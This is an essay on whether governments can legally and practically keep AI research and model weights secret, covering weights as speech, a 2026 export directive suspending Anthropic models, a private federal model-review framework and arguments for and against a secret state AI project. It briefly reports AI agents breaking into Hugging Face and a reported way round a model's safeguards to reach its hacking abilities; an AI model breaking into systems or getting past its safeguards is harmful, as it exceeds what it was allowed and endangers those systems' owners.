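The First Amendment probably protects AI algorithms but not model weights, according to Mark and Scher. Engineers write training algorithms as text, discuss them and learn them in graduate courses. No one discusses a trillion weights individually, and developers do not use them to communicate. Weights are closer to object code, the version of a program that only a machine can use. Mark and Scher add that courts might give algorithms less protection in a company than in a university, where academic freedom is also at stake.

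The printed books of the 1990s give a rough idea of how a formula differs from a model's weights. The transformer's central formula fits on one line. Printing a trillion weights at one byte each would take two trillion hexadecimal characters, or 500 million pages at 4,000 characters a page, and a person would learn practically nothing from reading them.

The precedent for denying protection to weights is weaker than Mark and Scher suggest. The appeals court in Bernstein's case expressed no opinion on whether object code is speech, because the dispute concerned only source code, but they read it as having refused to treat object code as speech. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, nevertheless reached the same conclusion about weights as Mark and Scher. His *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) argues that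 weights work mainly as instructions for machines, whereas people use source code to express ideas to each other.

Another contributor to Lawfare takes the opposite view, arguing that language models are models of expressive activity and so have a clear claim to the fullest First Amendment protection, though he admits that the point is contestable. His argument seems too broad, because a printing press also exists to produce speech, and the government can still require a licence to export one. But no Supreme Court decision rules the argument out. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, regards the status of weights as unclear and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system regardless. That is sensible, because a court could strike down a system without them in the first lawsuit against it.

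If algorithms count as speech and weights do not, the government has the most legal power over the part of a model that is easiest to guard. It could restrict the release of the weights file, which a company's security already protects. It would have little legal power to stop a researcher from publishing a one-page insight, and security measures would do little to prevent that either.

If a law classified AI research, the government would still have to enforce it, as Mark and Scher point out. An order against publication would be a classic prior restraint, and the government would have to show direct, immediate and irreparable harm, the test that Justice Stewart proposed in the Pentagon Papers case. Prosecuting an author after publication would avoid that test, but a trial might force the government to reveal or confirm more secrets.

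Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that AI had not yet demonstrated its destructive power. The evidence is stronger now, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The break-in would help the government justify limits on a particular model. It would help much less with a paper on cheaper training, because the paper harms nobody until someone uses it to build a model, which may take months. The one judge who blocked publication of nuclear data, in the *Progressive* case, overlooked a similar delay, but another judge might not.

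Requiring approval before a developer releases a model would be easier to defend. Courts accept licensing of speech if it comes with safeguards. Mark and Scher list four:

- The standards for approval have to be clear.
- The decision has to come promptly.
- The applicant has to be able to go to court.
- The government has to justify a refusal.

The government might also succeed with weaker evidence. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching listed terrorist groups how to resolve conflicts peacefully, without requiring proof that either group in the case was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher think a court could accept a future risk from AI-assisted biological weapons as justification on similar grounds.

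### Eighteen days in June

On 12 June 2026 the government restricted two finished models without any of this preparation. That afternoon Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could have access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent the letter. The requirement applied worldwide, including to foreign nationals in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

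The letter gave no details of the security concern. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says an American company had reportedly told senior officials that researchers had found a way round the models' safeguards that gave access to their full hacking abilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the technique as little more than asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The technique had turned up a few minor flaws that were already known, and Anthropic said OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find them too. Anthropic had an incentive to play down the problem, but the government published no evidence to contradict it.

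Officials used an "is-informed" letter, which privately notifies a company that a particular export needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. Those letters concerned specific customers, and no earlier one was known to cover all foreigners worldwide.

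The letter rested on two legal provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The department's regulations allow a licence requirement where an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown finds some factual basis for worrying about this, given what the models could reportedly do, but no precedent for using the rule to require licences for every country. A requirement that broad covers people with no evident link to those services, such as a Canadian lawyer checking a contract. Three days after the letter, Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the legal authority was plausible but the facts were unclear.

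On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the directive, arguing in part that it exceeded what Congress had authorised. The export statute exempts most decisions made under it from the usual judicial review, so a challenger has few other arguments.

Three days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, exempted selected partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He left the requirement for Fable 5 in place until 30 June, when he withdrew it for both models. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) counts 18 days from the first letter to the last.

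Bove (2026), in Fortune, reports that Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. The German broadcaster DW cites a letter, seen by Reuters, in which Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government. The government had therefore obtained some promises through the order. It withdrew the restriction a week after the lawsuit, which left the court with little to decide.

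Anthropic supports a legal power to block unsafe models, under a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." The June letter set no standard that other developers could follow, and the government offered its evidence only orally. A writer in Transformer called export control the administration's "fastest and least answerable instrument." By Anthropic's count, the product that this one letter removed from the market had hundreds of millions of users. In 1980 the Energy Department's lawyer accepted that the threat of using the Atomic Energy Act might matter more than the Act itself, and the June letter worked in much the same way.

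### Whether a reply is an export

Suppose a Canadian engineer at Anthropic's San Francisco office opens the file that holds Fable's weights. If the weights are controlled technology, the company has probably made a deemed export to Canada. Her brother in Toronto gets advice from Fable about a lease without seeing any of the model's weights, architecture or source code, but the Commerce Department's letter treated the two cases alike.

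Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether the brother's case is an export at all. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and in 2016 the department stated that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Mayer Brown points to three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department decided that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives neither technology nor source code. The opinions are still on the department's website. Congress is considering a Remote Access Security Act that would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department does not already have that power.

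The government's most promising reply is that access to a model may amount to a slow release of the technology through distillation. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese developers can extract a model's abilities by collecting millions of its answers. Harvard Law Review responds that the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though a determined engineer can work backwards from it to something like the source code.

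That comparison works for ordinary customers but is weaker for large-scale copying, because sixteen million exchanges may transfer a good deal of useful information even though three paragraphs about a lease transfer none. A rule aimed at bulk access, or at customers linked to a competing developer, would be easier to defend than one that covers every foreign user.

Rozenshtein has also suggested that a single answer from a model could itself be controlled technology if it contains information needed to make a controlled item. This theory would apply to an explanation of how to build a missile guidance system. It does not fit the June letter, because the department named the models rather than any particular output.

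For a state project, the engineer matters more than her brother. The government has a fairly strong legal case for controlling staff access to weights, and it could extend those controls to unpublished training methods by listing them as controlled technology. This would compartmentalize work by nationality in laboratories where many of the leading researchers are foreign, although the effect is softened because permanent residents do not count as foreign under these rules. An American colleague could still take the same knowledge to any company in the country.

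### The unpublished rulebook

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump had taken a much gentler approach. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary review of the most capable models. It specifically bars reading that part of the order as authority for compulsory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack.

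The review is supposed to begin with government testers measuring a model's hacking abilities by a classified method. The director of the NSA then decides whether the results make the model a "covered frontier model". If they do, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it. They also choose together which outside organisations, such as operators of critical infrastructure, will have early access.

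Officials presented the finished framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House on 4 August. The companies agreed to it, but the government did not publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported some of its terms, citing people familiar with the discussions. It reportedly applies to closed models that are state of the art and present a national security risk, though one source said nobody had clearly defined either condition. During the 30 days, the model is to stay in a high-security environment that logs all access, and even the developer's employees would have limited use of it. If that report is right, the framework would impose something close to compartmentalization on a private company for a month.

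Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework. Smaller developers fear that customers will prefer closed models because the government has reviewed them. The omission also weakens the review as a safety measure, because a month of testing would be more useful before an open release than before a closed one. A developer can switch off a closed model if the testers missed something, as Anthropic did in June, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. However, leaving open releases alone lets a government avoid the hardest arguments about free speech.

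On paper, a company can refuse to take part. But the June letter showed what else the government could do to a developer that displeased it, and in the same month the White House had told OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute described the result to Nolan as a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored a bill to give the job to a civilian agency, objects to burying it inside the national security apparatus. By mid-October outsiders still could not read the framework. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) asks which models the framework covers, who may see it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments.

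So far, the secrecy applies to the government's rules and tests. Neither the order nor the reported terms prevent a developer from publishing how it trained a model.

### The trouble with classifying mathematics

In December 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen said on the podcast *Honestly* that Biden administration officials had told him they could classify the mathematics behind AI, as the government had once classified whole areas of physics. This is his own account of private meetings, and he endorsed Trump after them, so it is weak evidence that anyone had such a plan. Mark and Scher expect that Congress would have to pass a law before the government could classify this mathematics, because the Supreme Court does not let agencies claim powers of great economic and political importance without clear authority from Congress.

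If Congress copied the Atomic Energy Act and made secret "all data concerning" the design or training of advanced AI, the law would cover university courses, the transformer paper and much of the software on the world's computers. The Atomic Energy Act is also broad, but it concerns weapons and a few rare materials. Engineers usually know whether they are working on uranium enrichment, and hardly any industry outside the nuclear one needs to enrich uranium. Even if Congress exempted everything already public, as China's draft export rules do, every student who improved on a published AI method would be creating secret data.

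A narrower definition would have to identify the methods that matter, and these may be ordinary mathematics. The formula that DeepSeek used to train R1 subtracts a group's average from each result and divides by the standard deviation. Statisticians have used it for more than a century, but DeepSeek applied it in a new way to a language model's answers. To make that use secret, Congress would have to describe it in the statute, where anyone could read it. Officials could instead keep the details in a classified guide, but then researchers outside the government could not know what they were forbidden to say.

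A method's importance may also become clear only years later. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer in June 2017 as a better way to translate languages such as German. A rule that covered only important discoveries would not have applied to the transformer then, and by the time it did, laboratories everywhere were using it. By contrast, officials in 1946 could be fairly sure that a new way of making plutonium mattered.

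Each obvious way of drawing the line has this kind of trouble:

| Definition | What it catches by mistake | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| All data on designing or training advanced AI | Coursework and most computer science research | Very little |
| Methods used in training runs above 10²⁶ operations | Standard methods that smaller models also use | A new method that someone has tried only on a small model |
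| Any technique that halves the cost of training | Harmless savings in fields such as weather forecasting | Several smaller savings that add up, and gains that appear only at large scale |
| Unpublished methods of named developers | Those companies' routine work | The same discovery at a university or abroad |

Checking papers one by one would not remove the difficulty, even though it would take few reviewers. The NeurIPS conference received more than 20,000 submissions in 2025, and about 23 full-time reviewers could read them all in a year at two hours each. Finding 23 people who can tell which papers will matter is much harder, since they could probably earn far more by using that knowledge themselves. A born-secret rule would also cover every conversation and chat message about the work before the paper existed.

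The last definition in the table is the most workable. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already has a similar power, since it can forbid people to disclose unclassified information about how private reactor operators guard their plants. Congress could likewise require the leading AI developers to protect their unpublished training methods. The developers would know that the law applied to them, and they could ask an official about doubtful cases. But they already keep most of those methods secret, so the law would mainly affect the papers they still choose to publish and the staff who leave. A student in Montreal who found the same technique could still publish it.

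## Whether a secret that lasts months is worth its cost

A state project that keeps its methods secret might stay a few months further ahead of a rival with plenty of chips. Some writers think those months could decide a war or leave time to prevent a catastrophe. Others doubt that a project could keep its secrets even that long, or think trying would do more harm than good.

The best-known case for state secrecy comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He launched an investment fund for AGI at the same time, as The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* notes, so he had money riding on the technology. The essay on security, *Lock Down the Labs*, and its companions rest on four premises:

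- A lead over China in the most advanced AI matters a great deal, even if it is short.
- Theft of American insights or weights would erase that lead.
- Private companies cannot keep out a determined state.
- A government project can.

Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want almost the opposite outcome, an international halt to frontier AI development, and they call a state project that races to build AI very dangerous. Yet they want much of the same secrecy. They write that governments may need to restrict publication of high-risk techniques, and they list the born-secret doctrine among the precedents to study. A halt would depend on governments tracking large stocks of chips, and every technique that saves computing makes dangerous work possible with a smaller, less visible stock.

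Their secrets would have to last for years or decades. That may be less difficult than it sounds, because a secret usually lasts until someone else discovers the same thing, and a halt would stop much of the research that leads to such discoveries.

### What a lead is for

Aschenbrenner gives a military reason and a safety reason for wanting a lead. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he points to the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people, and Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. He attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than any human, to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade, so that a lead of one to three years would be as decisive as the coalition's. If AI improved fast enough,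 he thinks a few months might be enough.

His safety reason is that a project with a long lead can stop for a while and still be ahead. A project two years ahead could delay for six months to make sure that it controlled its systems, but a project two months ahead would probably keep racing. Stafford and colleagues model a technology race in a study that Hatz summarises, and they also find that closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous.

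The safety reason is stronger. The military reason depends on AI speeding up the building and testing of weapons as well as their design, and Aschenbrenner admits that unknown obstacles could slow this down. The safety reason requires only that the leading project be willing to use its lead to slow down. Barnett and Scher doubt that a racing project would do this, because it would leave itself very little time for caution.

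Gibbons thinks nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, but also wants the US government to have time to deal with the threats from advanced AI. A government can gain time by delaying a model's release, without keeping secret how the developer trained it.

### Whether theft would erase it

Aschenbrenner estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to roughly a third each year. He thinks that by the time someone builds AGI, the accumulated American secrets could be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times more computing. At that yearly rate, this is a lead of two to four years. By comparison, he estimates that chip export controls raise Chinese developers' computing costs perhaps threefold.

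Events since June 2024 do not fit this well. He correctly expected the next breakthroughs to come from methods such as reinforcement learning, but he also expected a few American laboratories to pull far ahead unless their secrets leaked. Instead, DeepSeek had a working method about four months after o1-preview, and Chinese laboratories have since mostly taken six to eight months to match American advances. At his rate of progress, a seven-month lead is equivalent to only about twice the computing power, and a shortage of chips explains part of that lag.

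He could answer that the gap stayed small because the secrets did leak, as he had warned. Some probably did, but DeepSeek and Moonshot published similar methods in the same week, so leaks are unlikely to be the only reason.

Aschenbrenner also denies that tacit knowledge protects the leader. He argues that Chinese teams already know how to run large training jobs, so they need only the recipe, which an insider could pass on in a one-hour call. He is probably right about their skill, but teams that skilled can also find many recipes themselves.

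*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* discusses which hard step the United States could stop China from reproducing. The author doubts that scaffolding, the software that helps a model plan and use tools, is such a step, because a few engineers at the author's start-up built a pretty effective version in a few months. Chips and large data centres look like better candidates, and a government protects those by controlling exports rather than by silencing researchers.

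Whether a secret that lasts months is worth keeping depends largely on where AI progress comes from. According to the scaling hypothesis, AI improves mainly because developers train larger models with more computing power. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that spying is likely to matter more if this hypothesis is false. A rival could save years by stealing a rare idea if progress depends on one, but it needs little from its spies if progress mostly takes chips and it already has them.

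### Whether a state could do better

Aschenbrenner's evidence against the companies includes the opinion of an unnamed security expert, who thought China could probably steal the weights of an AGI even after a private crash programme, if it made the theft its top priority. The expert thought only something like a government project could cut the chance to single digits. This is one anonymous guess, but the reasons behind it are more persuasive. A government can investigate employees intensively, threaten leakers with prison and put soldiers round a data centre, and it knows more than any company about how foreign intelligence services work.

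He thinks methods can be protected too, since perhaps only dozens of people need the details of any one breakthrough. He cites trading firms that keep their advantage even though their staff could give it all away in an hour of conversation. Those firms are private, so the example also suggests that companies can keep compact secrets, at least from each other.

Some people in the industry are trying to prove him wrong about companies. *Security*, a talk by a co-leader of a cross-industry group of about 40 people, says the group aims to give American AI laboratories the option of the highest security level within three years.

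Toby Ord makes the main argument against the idea that a state can keep its methods secret. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), he estimates that key ideas would leak from a project as secure as Los Alamos roughly two months to two years after each breakthrough. Some wartime leaks fell near each end of that range. A summary of Britain's secret report on the bomb reached Moscow in September 1941, about when American scientists learned of its contents. American chemists isolated plutonium in early 1941, but Soviet spies did not report until March 1943 that reactors could make it for a bomb.

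Ord considers the objection that the Soviet Union was a special case because it could recruit so many communist sympathisers. He replies that a belief in open technology might motivate leakers today, though he calls his view a guess. Within his range, a leak after two months would leave hardly any lead to protect, while a leak after two years would give the project all the time that Aschenbrenner asks for. Ord concludes that nobody should put off safety research until just before AGI arrives, counting on a lead that may not exist. He does not conclude that secrecy is useless.

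A modern project would also face dangers that Groves did not. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a project built from existing parts, many of them from Asian supply chains, could have Chinese sabotage devices inside its data centres from the start. Replacing those suppliers would take years. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* predicts that protecting weights from foreign adversaries would require unprecedented security. Aschenbrenner's own list of successful spying operations includes the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the US government. His claim that a state would keep secrets better than a company is plausible, but he offers little evidence that it would keep them well enough.

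Leicht's *Locked Down* (August 2026) gave a reason to think a state's control could last. A government that controls the best AI can use it to watch for developers who are catching up, to monitor chips and to pull further ahead. This might work within the United States, where the companies depend on huge data centres and on the government's goodwill. The argument is much less convincing for China, whose data centres no American agency can inspect.

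### One sentence gets out

Suppose a US government project finds a way to train a model that does AI research better than the project's staff. An employee tells a journalist that the method works, but no other information leaks. Two rival governments have equally good researchers, but one has as many chips as the project and the other has a tenth as many.

To compare the leaks, this section assumes some numbers that are only illustrative. Each rival would need twelve months to find the method with no hint, or four months once it knows that a method exists, and then three more months to train the model. Twelve months is within Cottier's range for GPT-3, and four months is about what DeepSeek needed after o1-preview. The poorer rival must also wait until better algorithms have cut the computing needed to a tenth, which takes about 25 months if efficiency triples each year.

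| What leaks | Months until the rival with equal computing catches up | Months until the rival with a tenth catches up |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 | 40 |
| The fact that it works | 7 | 32 |
| The method | 3 | 28 |
| The weights | Almost none | Almost none, but it can run only a tenth as many copies |

The employee's sentence shortens the project's lead over the well-equipped rival by eight months. If the project then keeps the method secret, it still leads by seven months, rather than the three it would have if the method leaked too. With seven months, it could spend six on safety checks and still finish slightly ahead. When both sides have ample computing, the argument therefore depends on whether a few months matter. They do if the project would use them for safety, or if its model speeds up research so much that four months of its work equal several years of ordinary research.

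Leaking the method shortens the poorer rival's wait only from 32 months to 28, so the premise that stolen insights would erase the lead is false here. Most of the delay comes from the rival's shortage of chips. The bare fact that it can be done may do more damage than the table shows, because governments spend more readily on something they know to be possible. Ord notes that the Soviet Union expanded its programme immediately after Hiroshima. If the news persuades the poorer rival to double its computing every year, the wait falls from 32 months to about 22.

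If the weights leak, both rivals catch up almost at once, and everything depends on whether a state can guard a file.

The result changes again if the method is a very unusual idea. Suppose the well-equipped rival would need five years to find it unaided and two years with the employee's hint. Keeping the method secret after the hint is then worth two years instead of four months, and Aschenbrenner's fear of theft is fully justified. Most methods seem easier to find than this, but a project may not know how hard its own method is to find when it decides how tightly to guard it.

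### Slower work and fewer people

Against those months a project has to set the research it loses. Aschenbrenner accepts that security might slow American developers by 10 per cent. He argues that 90 per cent of the speed as a national edge is clearly better than none, which is what remains if rivals steal everything at once. But this comparison leaves out what rivals discover for themselves. If secrecy slows the project by a share c, and a rival working alone advances at a share r of the project's normal speed, then after T years of secrecy the project's lead is

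lead = (1 − c − r) × T.

If secrecy slows the project by 10 per cent and a rival works at half the project's normal speed, two years of secrecy produce a lead of almost ten months. If the rival works at 80 per cent of that speed, the lead is only about ten weeks. If secrecy slows the project by 30 per cent instead, the same rival ends up about ten weeks ahead.

Nobody has measured the slowdown, but *Implications of the AI Security Gap* predicts that state-proof security would slow research a lot, including safety research. Aschenbrenner's best reply is that the government will eventually impose strict security anyway, and that building it up gradually would do less damage than a sudden crackdown. This is a good argument for preparing early if the government does eventually crack down.

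Strict clearance rules would also exclude many of the project's foreign researchers. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he started up the first reactor in December 1942, and a rule that admitted only Americans would have kept him out. It would also have excluded Fuchs, but not Theodore Hall or David Greenglass, who were American. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* says the project's counterintelligence failed partly because the project could not be choosy about talent.

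In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner proposes a partial remedy, a pact with allies modelled on the wartime Quebec Agreement, in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the bomb. It could bring in British, Japanese and South Korean researchers, but it would not help the many Chinese researchers who now work in American laboratories.

### Findings that outsiders cannot check

If a state project announced that its newest model was safe, outside researchers could not repeat the tests or look for ones the project had left out. They might not even learn what the model could do.

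Aschenbrenner knows this problem from experience. According to The New Atlantis, he says OpenAI fired him in April 2024 for asking outside experts to comment on a document about safety research, which the company considered a leak. OpenAI may see the matter differently. A document about safety can easily contain details of how a model works, so rules against leaking those details tend to cover safety research too.

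The same difficulty arises between governments. Hatz describes Jeffrey Ding's study of American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety. Ding found that sharing complex safety technology takes a lot of trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information. An American AI project might discover a dangerous fault that Chinese models also had, but be unable to explain it without revealing its own methods.

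Supporters of secrecy can reply that a project could give outside experts security clearances to check its work, much as the weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore review each other's designs. This would catch many mistakes, but there would be few reviewers, and a manager who disliked their findings could withhold those findings from everyone else.

### Who oversees a secret project

Groves shows how much power a manager can gain in this way. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how he won arguments by pointing out that his opponents lacked secret information. Vannevar Bush, James Conant and Leo Szilard all expected the Soviet Union to build a bomb much sooner than Groves did, but the project's secrecy rules kept them from making their case properly. President Truman accepted Groves's view that the American monopoly would last a long time.

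The military kept information from its own planners too. In January 1946 a planning committee drew up an attack on 17 Soviet cities and assumed it would have 196 atomic bombs, half of them in reserve. At the end of that year the United States had about seven. The staff officers did not know how many bombs existed, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff complained that Groves denied them intelligence.

Some of this secrecy had little to do with spies. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* finds that the Manhattan Project's leaders put avoiding political oversight at home ahead of preventing espionage. Aschenbrenner notes that the project was kept secret from Congress and even the vice president. He does not want an AI project to repeat that, and suggests that the Senate confirm its most important officials.

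Formal powers of this kind may not be enough, because a legislature with the right to inspect a secret project may still decide not to. *Secret Innovation*, a theoretical study with two cases from the early Cold War, finds that researchers may exploit secrecy even when they want exactly what their managers want, and that managers may choose not to monitor them even when monitoring is free and perfect. One case is MKULTRA, the CIA's attempt to master mind control. The other is CORONA, which produced the first American reconnaissance satellites, so poor monitoring does not always end badly.

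Aschenbrenner replies that the alternative is worse, because company heads would control something like a weapon of mass destruction with no proper chain of command. Gibbons also worries about leaving such decisions to individuals. She points out that an American president can order a nuclear strike alone, while some other nuclear powers require more than one person to decide. Moving control of AI from a chief executive to a president would therefore not by itself spread the power more widely.

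Leicht thinks the state will take control whatever its critics say, and he focuses on how it should divide that control. He wants intelligence agencies to share power with civilian ones, the president with Congress, and the government with outside bodies. This would make it harder for an official like Groves to win every argument by withholding the facts. It would also give more people access to the secrets, which would somewhat increase the risk of leaks.

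### Rivals who assume the worst

A secret project also affects governments that learn of it but cannot see inside it. In October 1947 about 60 per cent of Americans believed that the Soviet Union was already making atomic bombs in quantity, as Zaidi and Dafoe report, while Groves expected this to take many more years. Those Americans badly overestimated Soviet progress, and Groves badly underestimated it. *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"* argues that post-war secrecy probably sped up the arms race, because supporters of the hydrogen bomb could rely on inflated estimates of Soviet capabilities.

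A country can even race against a rival that isn't racing. *Are you really in a race?* describes two American crash programmes that began out of fear of a rival. Germany had decided against a Manhattan Project of its own by 1942, and the Soviet Union decided against a large build-up of long-range missiles in 1958, while the United States was hurrying to close a supposed "missile gap". Better information about the rival might have slowed both programmes.

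A secret American AI project could have the same effect on China. Barnett and Scher expect such a project to alarm other countries, which might join the race or threaten to sabotage it. They ask whether very tight security could be harmful, because it stops governments from seeing what their rivals are doing. A government that cannot tell whether the Americans are a month or three years from superintelligence may decide waiting is too risky.

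Openness would not always calm a rival, though. If a project had a decisive result, publishing it would probably frighten China more than keeping quiet. Zaidi and Dafoe also acknowledge that secrecy can help enemies make peace, as it did when Nixon opened relations with China, because leaders can make offers that hawks at home would punish. It seems to help when the negotiations are secret but each side can see enough of the other's weapons to check its promises.

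Aschenbrenner rejects an early treaty because either side could break it by secretly racing ahead, and a few months' advantage might be enough to win. He would wait until the United States was clearly going to win, then offer China a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting limits. Hatz cites a study by Boudreaux and colleagues of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. They conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The United States was then the only country with atomic bombs, a position very close to the one Aschenbrenner wants to bargain from.
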